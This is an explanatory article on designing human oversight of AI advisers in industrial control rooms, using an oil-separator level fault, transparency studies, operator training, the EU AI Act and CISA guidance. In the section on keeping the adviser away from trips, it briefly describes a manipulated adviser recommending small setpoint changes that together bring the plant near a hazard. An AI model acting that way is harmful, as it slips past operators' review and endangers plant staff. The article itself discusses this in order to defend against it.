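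> The level may be 40 cm and falling (transmitter) or 60 cm and rising (flow balance). The cause could be a wrong level reading, a wrong flow reading, or oil leaving by another route. Could you please get a sight glass reading? At present rates, the nearest trip is 25 minutes away. Valve and setpoint advice is on hold.

The message gives both values without favouring either because the evidence does not show which is right. A single faulty flow meter could explain the gap, but only if it were badly wrong. The true inflow would have to be 0.04 m³ a minute, or the true outflow 0.07 m³ a minute.

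The sight glass is the right check because it doesn't depend on the transmitter or the flow meters. The board operator should ask the field operator what height the glass shows, without mentioning 40 or 60, because someone who expects a particular value may read a dirty glass as showing that value. The field operator should flush the glass before reading it.

Until the reading comes in, the adviser should withhold all advice that depends on the level. Closing the outlet valve would be correct if the transmitter is right, but it would fill the vessel faster if the flow balance is right. The adviser should not recommend a return to automatic either, because the controller would respond to the falling reading by closing the same valve. It should not average the two levels, because the screen would then show a steady, normal 50 cm throughout the ten minutes. These restrictions should not delay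 a trip or stop the operator from moving the valve or shutting down.

Suppose the field operator reports 59 cm. The board operator marks the transmitter as unreliable, and the adviser recalculates from the sight glass and the flows. It recommends opening the outlet valve until the outflow reaches 0.07 m³ a minute, which should lower the level by 1 cm a minute and bring it back to 50 cm in nine minutes. The screen should display a prediction that the operator can test, such as a sight glass reading of 54 cm after five minutes. If the sight glass still reads 59 cm at that point, the operator can tell that something else is wrong.

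If the field operator had reported 41 cm instead, the suspected cause would be a flow meter error or a leak. A leak large enough to explain the whole gap would lose 20 litres a minute, so the next message should be a request to look for oil on the ground.

### Showing what the automation is doing

The separator screen is an example of automation transparency, which means displaying what the automation is responsible for, what it is doing and why. The best evidence for transparency in process plants comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scale nuclear simulators.

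In the first two experiments, the displays showed the activity of individual devices, such as controllers, interlocks and protections, and the crews seemed to perform better as a result. In the third, automation took over the procedures and was shown in separate displays, and the benefit did not recur. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn against assuming that transparency works for software agents as it does for components. The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and how it was displayed, so it is hard to know which change mattered.

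For the separator, this supports showing the controller's mode, valve output and input next to the level. The case for a panel showing the AI adviser's reasoning is weaker and depends mostly on laboratory studies. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, helped by a program whose recommendations were right 75% of the time. When they could also see how the program had weighed factors like rain and fuel, they used its advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. The extra information therefore need not slow the operator down, at least in a simple task.

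This result warrants caution because the same paper reviews earlier experiments in which transparency mainly helped people accept right advice and did less to help them reject wrong advice. One found that transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. Jamieson and Skraaning also write that in twenty years of realistic process-control studies, human factors models were of little use in predicting performance, so a result from students choosing vehicles may not hold in a control room.

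*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that additional information improved performance only when a recommendation came with it. Designers who try to avoid automation bias by displaying the data and leaving out the advice may therefore see no improvement in performance.

Ecological displays show the physical constraints of the process, so that an abnormal state looks abnormal. On the separator, bars for inflow and outflow could sit on either side of the level, with an arrow showing which way the level should be moving. An arrow pointing up next to a falling level would be hard to overlook, even without an adviser. Catherine Burns and colleagues tested such displays with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator in 2008. The displays improved situation awareness in scenarios for which there was no procedure, mainly while operators were still detecting the problem, and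 made little clear difference elsewhere. This is useful because an AI adviser is least reliable on unfamiliar faults. The main drawbacks are that engineers have to work out the constraints of each unit and operators have to learn the new displays.

Designers also need to find out what is missing from the current screens. Andersson developed the System Representation Matrix for this purpose. It is a table that sets out the process, the control system, the interface and the knowledge an operator needs. In the separator case from Oil and Gas Facilities, the matrix would probably have revealed that the density figure affected the calculated level but was missing from the operators' screen. Practitioners who tried the matrix found it helpful for getting an overview, but we can't tell from this whether operators do better with the resulting screens.

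### Confidence figures

In the student experiment, showing participants how confident the program was in each recommendation had no overall effect on accuracy, speed or workload. About half of them saw this rating, which was either "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the rating was lower, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, took longer and found the task more demanding, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

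In an earlier study that the same paper describes, McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots updated confidence levels for a system's advice about ice forming on the aircraft. These pilots were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability, but many of them did the opposite of any low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right.

An operator who sees a low confidence figure knows that the reading is doubtful but not what to check. "Level 40 or 60 cm, please read the sight glass" is more useful than "level 40 cm, confidence 55%" and takes no longer to read. The figure may still help someone decide which of several warnings to look at first.

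### Asking the operator first

An operator who sees the advice first may look only for evidence that fits it. To prevent this, the system can prompt the operator for a diagnosis before displaying its recommendation. In the Mars-landing experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, participants first decided whether to land, then saw the AI's advice, and then made a final decision.

These experiments are weaker evidence for asking first than they may appear, because every participant answered before seeing the AI's advice. The benefit the researchers found therefore came from the background information. Even with that information, participants ended up agreeing with the AI in roughly 40% of the cases in which it was wrong. They also reported more effort and mental demand.

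The participants who got background information also found out whether they and the AI agreed about the conditions before either had judged the landing. Comparing observations first is a good principle for a plant, because an observation conflict is easier to settle before it becomes an action conflict. But the AI's judgement of the conditions was always correct in these experiments, even when its landing advice was wrong, so some of the improvement may have come from receiving correct information.

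On the separator, giving a diagnosis might take the operator a minute out of 25, which seems worthwhile for the practice alone. During an alarm flood, being asked for one would be a nuisance, so the adviser should not ask when time is short. Early warnings of disagreement also cause false alarms, and a limit tighter than 5 cm would produce more.

### Practising with wrong advice

None of the control-room trials reported giving operators deliberately wrong advice, but training can include it. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated process with help from a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the program fail a few times during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. They still did not check everything they should have, and the training did not rule out following a false diagnosis.

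The experiment is small, but it is closer to plant work than most of the evidence in this area. This training takes simulator time, which operators need anyway to keep their manual skills. Trainers should keep the failures fairly rare, because operators who see the adviser fail in half the exercises would learn to ignore one that is right 95% of the time in the plant. They should also vary the failures. Operators who have practised only with a stuck transmitter may learn to check the transmitter and overlook a faulty flow meter.

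### Keeping the adviser away from the trips

Koelemij would let AI optimise, advise and coordinate, but never change trip settings, alter shutdown logic or bypass a safeguard. Plants already require trips to be independent of control systems, and this proposal would apply the same requirement to AI.

No experiments support keeping the protective trip independent of the adviser, but they are hardly necessary. Independence takes none of the operator's time in normal running, though the plant has to pay for separate sensors and will sometimes shut down when a more sophisticated system might have avoided it. The adviser can still read the protective sensor over a one-way link and use it to check the transmitter, as long as nothing the adviser does can affect the trip.

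Trips do not remove every danger from bad advice. Koelemij points out that a manipulated system could make small changes that each look reasonable but together bring the plant closer to a hazard. Suppose the adviser recommends raising the level setpoint by 2 cm on each of ten shifts, and ten different operators accept. The level is now 20 cm nearer the high trip, although no operator approved a change of that size. The screen should therefore show the total change since an engineer last reviewed the setpoint.

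### Screens that rearrange themselves

An adaptive interface changes what it displays to suit the situation, and generative AI could compose new displays on the spot. During an upset on the separator, such an interface might hide the neighbouring units and show the level, both flows and the last maintenance record together. If it showed the right information, the operator could spend much less time searching.

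The objection to displays that move or remove information is that experienced operators know where to look. Someone who has checked the separator level in the same corner for ten years can read it at a glance and notices when something there looks odd. If the display moves the level, the operator has to search for it, probably during an upset, and if the display removes it, the operator may not realise that anything is missing.

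For *When Interfaces Adapt*, a master's thesis on oil and gas control rooms, Öberg (2026) interviewed eight operators, drew up six design principles and discussed them with six designers in a workshop. The principles favour limited and predictable adaptation, a stable layout and operator control over the interface. The thesis also cites research in which menus that changed over time increased mental load compared with fixed ones. Nobody has yet tested the principles in a working prototype, so they remain informed opinion.

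A sensible compromise is to keep the main process graphics fixed and put generated content in a separate panel. The flow-balance message would always appear in that panel, and the level would stay in its corner. Operators may lose little by this. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people choose how much of the automation's reasoning to see, and they used the advice no more accurately than with a fixed setting. Users made the choices in that study, not software, but the result suggests that a well-chosen fixed display is hard to improve on.

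### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

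Article 14 clearly covers refusals but does not mention input corrections, so a system might comply even if the operator can reject its advice but cannot tell it that a transmitter is broken.

Most AI advisers in process plants may not be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into that category. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product. The second covers a list of uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The list can therefore cover safety components in a power station or gas pipeline, but it does not mention refineries, chemical plants or oil pipelines. AI there would normally be high-risk only through the product route, for example as part of a protective device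 on a pressure vessel.

According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, for an infrastructure system to be high-risk, the authorities must also have designated the company using it as a "critical entity". The same program could therefore be high-risk at one gas company but not at another.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, redefined "safety component". The term covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. It excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of assisting users or optimising performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

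An adviser that saves steam is probably outside this definition. The separator adviser is harder to place, since bad advice about the level could contribute to an accident, but the operator or the trip could still prevent it. The draft guidelines came out before the new definition, and their examples don't settle this. Under the guidelines, a program that detects anomalies in electricity grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns, but not if it detects them so that a human operator can check them.

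In another example, the European Commission classes a program that warns a grid control centre of coming outages as not high-risk, partly because a false warning would not cause an outage. This reasoning does not account for the opposite error, in which operators take the absence of a warning to mean that all is well.

The July amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The main technical requirements for machinery will move into the separate law on machines, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

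Systems already in use before these dates are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. This could discourage model changes. A company that discovers a flaw in its adviser in 2029 might hesitate to correct it if doing so would bring the whole system under the Act.

Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they use, whatever its risk class, although under the amended text they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

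### Official guidance on AI in plants

Security agencies have written more directly about control rooms. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA published with eight partner agencies, covers the computers and devices that run physical processes.

Much of the guidance agrees with the separator design. It recommends that operators learn to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. Companies should log what the AI does, set limits beyond which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control, and ask vendors for a way to switch AI features off. The guidance says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also advises caution with AI that acts directly on the process, because problems can escalate before operators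 notice.

Some of the guidance needs adapting. CISA suggests passing recommendations from more passive AI through the company's existing change management. That works for a recommendation to service a generator next month, but it is too slow for a valve adjustment for the next ten minutes. The agencies also encourage companies to ask for explanations from AI, but acknowledge it is unclear whether current explanation techniques are good enough for plants.

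### Can the operator really intervene?

A company can meet every formal requirement and still have an operator who cannot intervene in time. The Enbridge staff had the authority to stop the pumps but misunderstood the leak alarm.

It is easier to check in advance whether operators will have enough time than whether they will understand. Suppose the level in the separator starts at 50 cm and the high trip is set at 85 cm. The transmitter falsely shows the level falling by 1 cm a minute, while the true level rises by either 1 or 4 cm a minute.

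| Step | Rise of 1 cm/min | Rise of 4 cm/min |
|---|---|---|
| Gap reaches the 5 cm limit | 2.5 min | 1 min |
| Operator reads the warning and gives a diagnosis | 1 min | 1 min |
| Field operator walks to the vessel, flushes and reads the glass | 10 min | 10 min |
| Operator opens the valve and the level stops rising | 2 min | 2 min |
| Total time needed | 15.5 min | 14 min |
| Time available before the trip | 35 min | 8.75 min |

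The operator has the same screen, training and legal powers in both cases. The slow rise leaves more than enough time for the field operator to read the sight glass, but with the fast rise the vessel trips first. Skipping the diagnosis would save only a minute.

These times are invented, and a plant would have to measure its own. It could do this properly by feeding the adviser a false reading on a simulator and recording how long its own crews take to reach the right action, including crews on a night shift with other units to run. The company would then know in which upsets its human oversight works, in which it depends entirely on the trip, and what to improve. In this example, adding a second transmitter that measures the level on a different principle would replace the ten-minute walk and cut the total for the fast rise to about four minutes.
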